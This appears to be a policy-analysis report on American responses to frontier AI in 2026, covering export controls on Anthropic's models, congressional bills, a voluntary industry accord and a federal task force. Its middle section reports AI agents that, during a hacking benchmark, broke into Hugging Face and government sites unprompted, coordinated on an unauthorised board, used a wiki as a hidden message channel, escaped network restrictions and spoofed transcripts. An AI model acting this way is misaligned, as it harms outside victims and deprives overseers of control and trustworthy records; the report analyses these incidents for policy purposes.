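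Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions the letter cited. One covers military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, so it is an odd basis for denying access to a British hospital. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An expert quoted by Reuters said the Commerce Department had never used it before.

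American law also treats some transfers inside the country as exports. If a company in Ohio gives a controlled design to a French engineer working there, the law can count this as a "deemed export" to France. A deemed export happens only when technology or source code is "released". A person who prompts Fable 5 sends text to a server and gets text back without seeing the program or its weights, so lawyers disagreed about what, if anything, the user had received.

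| What might be exported | Why it might count | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model weights | Whoever has them has the model | Customers never receive them, so the control would mainly reach foreign staff |
| Access to the running model | A foreign lab could train its own model on the answers | Commerce said in 2016 that potential access is not a release |
| The model's answers | Information needed to develop or use a controlled item can itself be controlled | The letter named the models and did not specify any such items |

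The government's best argument for controlling access is that foreign labs could copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions, a risk Anthropic itself had often warned about. But deemed-export rules exclude object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. *Harvard Law Review* therefore doubts that the possibility of copying alone turns access into a release.

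Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal framework at least plausible. He also noted that in January the House had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, sets out the case for the government, which is that officials should stop a possible export first and argue about the technical merits later. That makes sense in an emergency, but it assumes that access is an export. A legal challenge could also have raised the free-speech question that *Bernstein* left open in the 1990s.

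Legion LegalTech, which had built its platform on Fable 5, sued the government on 23 June. It claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm and asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The company dropped the case after access returned, according to its law firm's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so the court never decided whether prompting a model counts as exporting it.

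### The quarrel with the Pentagon

Anthropic had been in a dispute with another part of the government, the Pentagon, since the start of the year. The Pentagon wanted a contract allowing it to use the company's models for "any lawful purpose", without Anthropic's exclusions for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. When the two sides failed to agree, the administration told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and in March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally labelled the company a supply chain risk. The government usually reserves that label for firms connected to foreign adversaries and had apparently never publicly applied it to an American one.

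Anthropic challenged the designation in two cases. An appeals court in Washington refused on 8 April to suspend it, while Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, granted a preliminary injunction against it. Government lawyers argued that AI models are so large and opaque that the Pentagon cannot inspect them as it would hardware. In late August Lin ruled the designation unlawful. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), she noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after applying the label, which made little sense if it feared sabotage. National security, she wrote, was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". The narrower case in Washington was still pending when WNYC's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* reported Lin's ruling.

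### Punishment or precaution?

Many people read the June order as a continuation of the government's conflict with Anthropic. Hegseth celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Officials reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models, although OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* cites an Axios source who said the White House wanted to send a message: "Companies will not screw with the White House." The order also went far beyond its stated purpose of keeping the models from military-intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries of concern.

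Good evidence also supports the security reading. The NSA wanted controls before Amazon's finding reached the White House. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that officials acted partly on suspicions that a China-linked group had got hold of Mythos. The evidence for this is unknown, and Anthropic said the White House never raised it. Bessent, who took Jassy's warning to the administration, did not appear hostile to Anthropic. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) describes him working to repair the company's relations with the White House earlier in the year.

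The White House also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few approved partners, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models* (Gold, 2026). This weakens the claim that officials cared only about Anthropic, although OpenAI received a request rather than an order like Anthropic's. An official told Axios that no other model then on the market had reached Mythos's level.

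Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, said he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare" against Anthropic or extreme national security hawkishness. The motives may have been mixed. Security worries explain why officials wanted to act, and the order's withdrawal after 18 days fits that motive better than a plan to ruin the company. Bad relations help explain why officials gave Anthropic so little time and believed so little of what it told them. Judge Lin's ruling makes retaliation more believable, but it concerned a different department's action under a different law.

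### Rasser's case for a review agency

Rasser, writing three weeks after the order ended, argues that Congress should create an AI security review agency. His case does not depend on the order having been retaliation, and goes roughly as follows:

1. The United States has no trusted, standard process for checking a claim that a frontier model is dangerous, and no remedies in proportion to the danger.
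2. Without one, officials resort to emergency export controls and private pressure, which leave room for politics and personal dislikes.
3. Good evidence does not solve this, because even a correct decision about Fable 5 would have meant taking one company's word over another's.
4. It is unsettled whether export law covers access to a model on an American server, so emergency action needs its own legal basis.

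He concludes that the agency should have powers written for the purpose, enough money, protection against capture by industry, and a way for allies to recognise its findings. It would apply the same process to every developer.

The first premise is a little too strong, because CAISI was already testing models and officials were still building the voluntary system that Trump had ordered ten days earlier. But neither provided a set procedure for the Amazon dispute or any remedy other than a request or a ban.

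One objection is that the industry would capture the agency. The agency would need people who understand frontier models, and many of them have worked for the labs or hope to. The biosecurity panels had this problem. Rasser replies that the present system is already captured, since officials decided a public matter on private claims that nobody had validated. Officials did depend on Amazon for the finding, though "captured" is not quite the right word, because the order hurt a company in which Amazon had invested at least $13 billion. An agency with its own testers would have depended on Amazon less.

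The other objection is that the agency could be politicised. A president hostile to one lab could appoint an equally hostile head, and a clear statutory power to withdraw a model would be more dangerous than a stretched export law. Rasser answers that the agency only has to be better insulated than the current arrangement. That standard is low, but a new agency would not automatically meet it. Much would depend on whether the law required written reasons and a quick appeal. Anthropic waited about five months for Lin's ruling on the Pentagon's label, and few companies could keep their best product off the market for that long while they appealed.

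Amodei had himself called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, with outside assessment and protection against favouritism. Congress could write those protections into law and give CAISI the job instead of creating a new agency. Rasser's argument for a fair procedure is therefore stronger than his argument for a new institution.

### From a call to an order in a day

The US government issued a binding order within about a day of Jassy's warning, its strongest act of compulsion against a frontier lab in 2026. Alexander Sachs, by comparison, took 70 days to get Einstein's letter to Roosevelt. Jassy already had a call with the White House scheduled, and his company invested in Anthropic and supplied its computing power, so officials had little reason to think he was attacking a rival. The law also let them act by letter, as the Dutch government did when it required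 a licence for Fouchier's bird flu paper.

Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, as reported by S&P Global (2026). When asked who had done the evaluation, he named CAISI. Anthropic says that CAISI has tested both the old and the new safeguards and considers them extraordinarily strong. If CAISI checked Amazon's finding only after Jassy's call, it had about a day to do so. Kessler also confirmed that other departments did not review the order. Officials may have acted on more than Jassy's warning, since The Decoder reports that five other companies also helped trigger the crackdown. But Anthropic understood that the government had seen only one possible jailbreak, and nobody outside government is known to have verified Amazon's finding before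 the order went out.

The rule for warnings discussed with Pearl Harbor can justify acting on weak evidence. If missing a real threat would do nine times as much harm as shutting down a safe model, officials should act when the probability of a threat is above 10 per cent. But most of the harm from the June shutdown fell on Anthropic and its customers. If officials counted only a fifth of that harm, they would act at any probability above about 2 per cent.

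The export order also changed what "voluntary" meant in Executive Order 14409. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path the executive order laid out. In June the bureau had used one of those tools against a company, although government testers had examined its model before release.

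## AI agents in other people's systems, July to September 2026

The June export order dealt with foreigners who might misuse a model, but the incidents that followed involved no such person. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Other labs then disclosed breaches by their own agents, and some of OpenAI's agents had been probing US government websites. On 14 September, President Trump called fears of AI taking over the world a hoax. On 29 September, he signed a voluntary safety accord with six companies.

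### A test that got out

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack, and had switched off some of the safeguards that its customers' versions have. The agents broke into Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to attack anyone. OpenAI (2026) first explained that they did it to get the benchmark's solutions, but METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, later concluded that they did it mainly to find out how the scoring program worked.

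OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. The counts come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment, but OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). They found that 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined were spoofed, so even an inspector with full access to a lab's records could be misled.

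Hugging Face noticed the intruder itself and announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI detected its agents' part in the attack on 19 July, three days after that announcement and eight days after the attack began. It told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July.

The behaviour behind the attack first appeared in May, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warnings. On 19 July agents also broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure twice, in one case with stolen company credentials (Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026)). Wohlstetter's account of Pearl Harbor centres on warning signals scattered among several agencies, whereas in this case OpenAI held nearly all the signals and officials never received them.

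An internal research model that OpenAI had never intended to release drove most of the attack. Executive Order 14409 would probably not have alerted the government to it, because the order invites labs to submit models shortly before giving them to partners. The danger arose earlier, while the lab was still finding out what the model could do.

### The other disclosures

As well as breaching Hugging Face, OpenAI's models had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on other services, and Axios' *Second OpenAI agent incident tied to cybersecurity testing benchmark* (2026) reported that they had reached the systems of a customer of Modal, a cloud computing firm. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April, and in September it disclosed a fourth incident. Meta and Google reported breaches too.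 OpenAI acknowledged that one of its later incidents happened during a test run by UK AISI, so moving such tests into a government institute does not by itself make them safe.

OpenAI was slower to discuss some incidents than others. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had kept quiet for weeks about agents using the site as a message board. According to CTech, OpenAI then conceded that its disclosure practices "need to expand" and said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

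On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used US government websites in unexpected ways over the summer. They had taken public information from two sites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, and used Census Bureau data. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) adds that the agents reposted SEC information elsewhere online without being asked and found developer keys for Education Department data.

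The same day, Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, said agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. Education Week's *OpenAI's Models Probed Websites of Department of Education, Other Agencies* (2026) reports that Transluce also found rogue activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce Departments and at websites in five states, though it could not clearly attribute all of this to OpenAI. The SEC and the Education Department said they had found no harm. Most of the activity OpenAI had reviewed by then was ordinary research on public pages.

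| Incident | When | Lab knew | Public knew | Federal action that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July | 21 July, 10 days after the attack began | Senate inquiry in early September, about seven weeks after disclosure |
| Anthropic's first three breaches | From April | By 30 July | 30 July, three to four months after the earliest | White House Accord, 61 days after disclosure |
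| US government websites | Summer | By 25 September | 25 September, weeks or months later | White House Accord, four days after disclosure |

The last column shows the order of events, not whether one caused the other. The number of disclosures in ten weeks also does not prove that agents were misbehaving more often. METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. After July the labs had a reason to search their old records, and such a search is also how an agent's entry into an Australian Medicare portal in June became news in September.

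### Warnings from the people who build it

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's announcement, lab employees published an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that AI could "kill us all in a decade", as quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested, which makes his sincerity easier to believe but is not evidence that he is right.

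In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside the labs, that companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed unilaterally to hosting outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI also agreed that the pace should slow. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, briefed Congress, and on 23 September Altman and Amodei addressed the United Nations Security Council.

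Einstein warned President Roosevelt privately in 1939. In 2026 most of the insiders spoke in public, so Congress and voters heard them at the same time as Trump did, as happens with a focusing event in Birkland's account. Public warnings are harder for officials to suppress, but they also prompt immediate public argument about the motives of the people giving them.

### Do the labs gain from alarm?

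Trump made a version of that argument on 14 September, when he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". He assumed that strong rules would ruin the labs. Many critics of the industry think the labs stand to gain. They argue that warning that a model is dangerous also advertises how capable it is, and that the largest labs can afford audits and lawyers that would bankrupt a smaller competitor. An agreed slowdown would also benefit whoever is already ahead.

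The sums involved make the suspicion reasonable. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, notes that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus contained both a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A prospectus is weak evidence either way, because American securities law requires companies to disclose serious risks to investors, and lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of.

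The better reply is that a forecast that AI may one day destroy humanity does a lab little harm and may flatter its engineers, whereas admitting that its agents broke into another company's computers invites lawsuits and gives customers a reason to leave. OpenAI stayed silent about the German wiki, as though it expected such news to hurt it. Basu also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems.

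The Frontier Act, one of the main bills before Congress, also fits the theory badly, because it would scale audits to a company's revenue and resources and so put the heaviest duties on the largest labs. A lab might still prefer it to fifty different state laws. Officials who distrust the labs' forecasts therefore have good reason to discount them, but they have little reason to doubt the Hugging Face breach, because the victim found it first.

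### Companies stop before anyone orders them to

On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. By the end of the month, Anthropic had also halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier kinds of training for several weeks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) refers to "pacing capabilities when needed".

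OpenAI stopped training its latest models again on 25 September, hours after it disclosed the activity on government websites. The Associated Press linked the pause to that disclosure, while OpenAI attributed it in a report to an agent that had got past network restrictions on 20 September. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again. Three days later the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

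OpenAI decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough to restart, and outsiders have no obvious way to check. In the 1974 biologists' moratorium, by contrast, Berg and his colleagues published their requests, and other scientists could see whether a laboratory complied.

### Many bills, no vote

The best sign that these incidents moved Congress more than any earlier evidence about AI is a letter from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. In the letter, quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), they wrote that attacks by swarms of rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the harm such agents could do. They wanted a vote on a bill they had introduced in September 2025. Hawley also opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, and other members offered proposals.

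| Proposal | Sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | One Republican, one Democrat | Create a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems |
| Frontier Act, July | Jay Obernolte (Republican), Lori Trahan (Democrat) and four others | Require audits, and let the commerce secretary suspend development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| AI Kill Switch Act, 23 July | Ted Lieu (Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Make developers able to shut their advanced systems down |
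| Ban on superintelligence, announced 3 September | Bernie Sanders (independent), Greg Casar (Democrat) | Permanently forbid companies to develop or deploy it |
| Stop Rogue AI Act, announced 9 September | Josh Gottheimer (Democrat), Mike Lawler (Republican) | Have NIST write guidelines for finding and controlling AI agents |

Gottheimer and Lawler cited Hugging Face directly. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI's announcement, so they had probably been working on it already. This fits Kingdon's theory, since the incidents gave existing proposals a new problem to solve.

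The proposals did not advance that month. On 16 September Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, asked the Senate to speed up another kill-switch bill by unanimous consent, a procedure any senator can block, and Rand Paul, also a Republican, blocked it. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul asked whether doctors would need a kill switch in software for checking prescriptions and proposed a committee to study the risks. Kennedy refused because another study could mean more delay.

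A Republican objection also blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, although the Senate passed two of his other bills, one of them on cybersecurity in health care (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The most promising talks, between Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, had stalled by 29 September. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In the House, Speaker Mike Johnson had warned against rushing, and members left for six weeks.

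The first claim therefore holds for attention but not for votes. Nothing earlier, including Mythos Preview and the Claude Code espionage campaign, had led to so many bipartisan proposals in so short a time. But the House had passed its bill to extend export law to remote access in January, six months before the Hugging Face breach, when lawmakers were worried about China.

Even the attention is hard to attribute to the agents alone. The Hugging Face attack was public from July, but Solender describes a fresh wave of bipartisan efforts in the week after current and former lab employees gave their warnings in September. The breach, by then seven weeks old, gave those warnings a concrete example, and they revived interest in it. Either one may not have drawn the same attention without the other.

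On 30 September, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed that the agency was also investigating the labs. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, in which case the incident cannot have prompted it.

### From "hoax" to accord in fifteen days

By 14 September Trump had dismissed both the insiders' warnings and the case for new rules. He also said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Two weeks later he brought the heads of the industry to the White House to sign a document about AI safety.

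In between, Trump had met President Xi Jinping of China and agreed to share information on AI dangers. News then broke that agents had been probing federal websites, and OpenAI's pause followed within hours. Basu presents the accord as Washington's response to the whole series of safety failures, without singling out one cause. The accord's wording points to the agents, because the companies promised to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

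Trump's view of regulation had changed much less than the ceremony suggested. After the news about the government websites, he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and on the morning of the signing he promised not to "stifle" AI. Because the agreement had companies supervise themselves, it allowed him to respond to the incidents without accepting the regulation he had rejected.

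### Four layers of control

Six people signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence for their companies on 29 September: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign.

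The one-page accord describes four layers of control for a company that trains or deploys frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in hacking, biology and chemical threats.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
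4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

Suppose a lab's agent enters a hospital's network during a test. The first layer is meant to detect the intrusion, and the second is meant to identify why the controls allowed it. The auditor would later judge whether the repair works, and the board committee would hear about any failure. No step requires the lab to tell the government, the public or the hospital. The companies promise to meet regularly to set standards, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that they have no common auditor and no agreed method of testing. Two labs could therefore both report passing an audit after very different examinations.

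Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, written by someone who negotiated agreements for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), explains why the accord binds no one. CFIUS reviews foreign investments for security risks, and a statute requires its agreements to be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The AI accord is neither a law nor an executive order. Its signatories wrote that they "believe" each company "should" have the four layers. A CFIUS lawyer would strike out both words because nobody can prove that a company has broken a commitment worded that way.

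That reading is slightly too harsh, because the signatories also wrote that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A public commitment can have some indirect legal effect. If a lab told customers that an independent auditor had checked its models when none had, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive. But the offence would be misleading customers, and a lab that openly abandoned the four layers would face no penalty under the accord.

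Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. His adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Amodei called it only "a start", and the text itself allows that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. The Biden administration's voluntary commitments of 2023 were more detailed. The new accord's main addition is a role for boards of directors, who have legal duties to shareholders and may take an auditor's bad report more seriously than an engineering team would.

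### Why the President did not compel

The second claim, that the incidents did not lead Trump to impose mandatory measures, is true up to the end of September. This needs explaining, because in June his administration had taken two models offline within about a day over a jailbreak that had harmed nobody. The breach of Hugging Face did have a victim, yet 70 days after OpenAI admitted it, Trump's response was a voluntary accord.

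Part of the reason is probably legal. The Commerce Department could at least argue that giving foreigners access to Fable 5 was an export. But the July agents escaped from a test inside an American company, and the test used a model that nobody outside was supposed to have. Export law might have covered OpenAI's foreign employees, but it was not written to make a company test its models more carefully. The Defense Production Act might have let the government require that, though lawyers dispute how far the Act goes.

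Who posed the threat also mattered. In June officials said that Chinese or Russian military intelligence might get hold of a model, so a restriction could be presented as keeping something from a rival. In September the danger came from American labs themselves, and any restriction would have slowed them down. After the news about the government websites, Trump said, "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot". In Copenhagen School terms, he was the audience whose consent mattered most, and he did not accept that rogue agents threatened the country more than losing that lead would.

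The labs' own pauses made it easier for Trump to wait. OpenAI had already stopped training its latest models before he had to decide anything, so an order to stop would have added little that week. He would have faced a harder choice if OpenAI had refused to stop after its agents turned up on federal websites, and we cannot infer from the autumn's events what he would have done. On the day of the signing he said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, and within a week he had named the head of a task force.

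## American institutions take charge, October to December 2026

By the autumn of 2026 the NSA, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the Pentagon all had some say over frontier AI, and nobody below the president coordinated them. On 4 October Trump assigned Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to coordinate them as head of a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force. On 3 November voters gave the Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January 2027.

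### Clayton's task force

The director of national intelligence oversees the country's intelligence agencies and is the president's main intelligence adviser. Clayton had held the post for two months. He had previously been the US attorney for the Southern District of New York and, in Trump's first term, chairman of the SEC, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026).

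His three vice-chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members, and Hindustan Times adds Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. The NSA and the health department also have seats, according to N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, a Croatian summary of POLITICO's reporting on the charter. Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and the investor David Sacks are outside advisers.

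Under the charter, the task force must propose ways for government and companies to prepare for and respond to AI threats. It must also write a report on AI's risks, covering cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the potential harm from overregulation. Its work also covers banks, energy, transport, farming and the emergency services, with special attention to biosecurity and the water supply. Hindustan Times reports that members will consider whether the law should require labs to tell the government about breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around safeguards. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, no federal law clearly required the company to tell the government.

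The report is due in 120 days, which is 1 February 2027 if counted from Trump's announcement or 12 February if counted from the first meeting on 15 October. Susie Wiles, White House chief of staff when the members adopted the charter, could extend the work or hand it to another agency. The task force could therefore close in February or continue for years, and Congress would have no vote on either.

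At the task force's first meeting, members chose three subjects: cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". They asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts, to report on the risks in each. They also agreed to draw up procedures for labs to warn the government early about breaches and jailbreaks, and to set up a committee through which the Justice Department, the FTC and other agencies would coordinate enforcement and consumer protection. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reports that, according to the White House, nobody discussed new laws or rules. Sacks also sits on the science council, so he is helping to write a report for a task force he advises.

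The task force has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026), and no budget for it has come to light. It cannot order a lab to do anything, but it can ask its members to use their existing powers, some of which are large. The FTC can investigate a company, for example, and the Pentagon can stop buying from one. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the task force had no lasting strategy authorised by Congress.

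Temporary bodies without powers have mattered before. The commission that President Clinton appointed in July 1996 only wrote a report, but it led to his May 1998 directive on protecting essential industries. Roosevelt's Uranium Committee had the president's attention and a little money but nothing specific to recommend, and it achieved much less. Clayton's group will probably be judged by whether its report contains something an official could carry out.

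In a television interview on 12 October, Kupor suggested having outside auditors report to company boards while officials keep the ability to check and enforce compliance, according to MeriTalk. "We're not just going to sit around and wait for the companies", he said. On 3 December the task force met the signatories of the White House Accord, who agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January (CNA). The administration has not explained how it will check whether they do.

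### The framework that outsiders cannot read

The Treasury, the NSA and CISA finished the voluntary framework for early access to models by 1 August, as Executive Order 14409 required. But the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

The largest companies have read the secret review framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that when officials previewed it, they largely left out open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to use. A lab that knows the rules can plan its tests and release dates around them, while a newcomer has to guess. In September a coalition of groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the text.

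Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the administration's AI testing framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to many federal records. The government handed over 132 pages in September, but they revealed almost nothing (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). Around the end of October, the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with the group (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). There is no sign that the administration has published the framework since.

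Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. His article for the legal publication Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), lists what outsiders still could not find out in mid-October, including which models the framework covers and whether a participating lab may still share a model with a foreign government. The second question matters to Britain because its AI Security Institute depends on such access.

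Conner makes the fuller argument in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). He starts with the June shutdown of Anthropic's two models, ten days after an order that disclaimed compulsory licensing, and OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 two weeks later, at the government's request. Sam Altman announced the limited release as "bad news", and the broad launch came after Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI its approval. Conner concedes that no single step amounts to licensing, but argues that together they let the president decide what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it.

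People with different politics had reached the same conclusion in June. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, described an involuntary approval system in *What Should Be Done* (2026), as did the technology journalist Lee (2026) in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*.

OpenAI was legally free to refuse. As Just Security points out, the administration could not lawfully have made licensing compulsory without a statute, and courts would quickly have blocked an attempt. The lack of legal compulsion makes Conner's complaint more serious, because a lab that agrees to wait after a phone call has no written refusal to challenge in court, as a company denied a real licence usually would.

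A better objection is that all of Conner's examples date from June and early July, before the agencies had finished the framework. They show that one lab obeyed an order and another accepted a request while that order was still in force, but not what the agencies ask for in the framework. The framework could turn out to limit this kind of pressure by setting out a regular procedure, in which case the White House could answer Conner by publishing it.

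Conner also describes a possible abuse in which officials secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and exclude the Democratic National Committee. He has no evidence that anyone has planned this. He would keep the power to stop a model, but proposes that Congress grant it for short periods, with public disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the president.

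### Who can do what

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, looked well established in May. It had agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic and had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Labs often gave it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, because testers can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to help with hacking. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the agreements also allowed testing in classified settings.

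By November the centre had lost two directors and stopped publishing its findings. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares to become its director in April. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that he lasted four days, after White House officials worried about his ties to Anthropic. His successor left after a few months, and the head of NIST has been standing in. The centre now has a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

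Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* quotes critics who fear that politics will now shape the centre's findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more money. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

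| Institution | Legal power over frontier AI | Action in 2026 | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Sets security requirements for classified and military systems; decides which models count as "covered" | Tested Mythos; helped write the framework; warned about encryption | Secret standards, and its own uses for software flaws |
| CISA | Can give binding directions to civilian agencies, but only advice to companies | Helped write the framework; joined the encryption statement | Recent cuts to staff and budget |
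| CAISI (now CAISSI) | None; labs take part by agreement | Agreements with five labs; over 40 evaluations by May | $10 million a year, no permanent head, no published reports |
| Treasury | Financial sanctions and oversight of national banks | Helped write the framework; has charge of the clearinghouse for software flaws | Companies join the clearinghouse only if they wish |
| Commerce | Export licences for chips and, arguably, for models | Forced two models offline; tightened some chip rules in November | Unsettled law on models; investigations into its chip licences |
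| Pentagon | Chooses its suppliers and can exclude a company as a security risk | Labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk | A federal judge ruled the label unlawful |
| FTC | Can investigate companies and act against deceptive or unfair conduct | Opened an inquiry into the labs | Usually acts after the harm |
| Congress | Laws, money and subpoenas | Many bills and hearings | Needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote |
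| States | Their own safety and consumer laws | California's law on large developers; many new officials elected | The Justice Department can sue, and Congress can override them |

The NSA and CAISI know the most about what models can do, but neither can keep one off the market. The Commerce Department can try, relying on an export law. CAISI is part of that department, so in principle the commerce secretary has both testers and a means of compulsion. He used the export law in June, and outsiders still don't know how much the testers influenced that decision.

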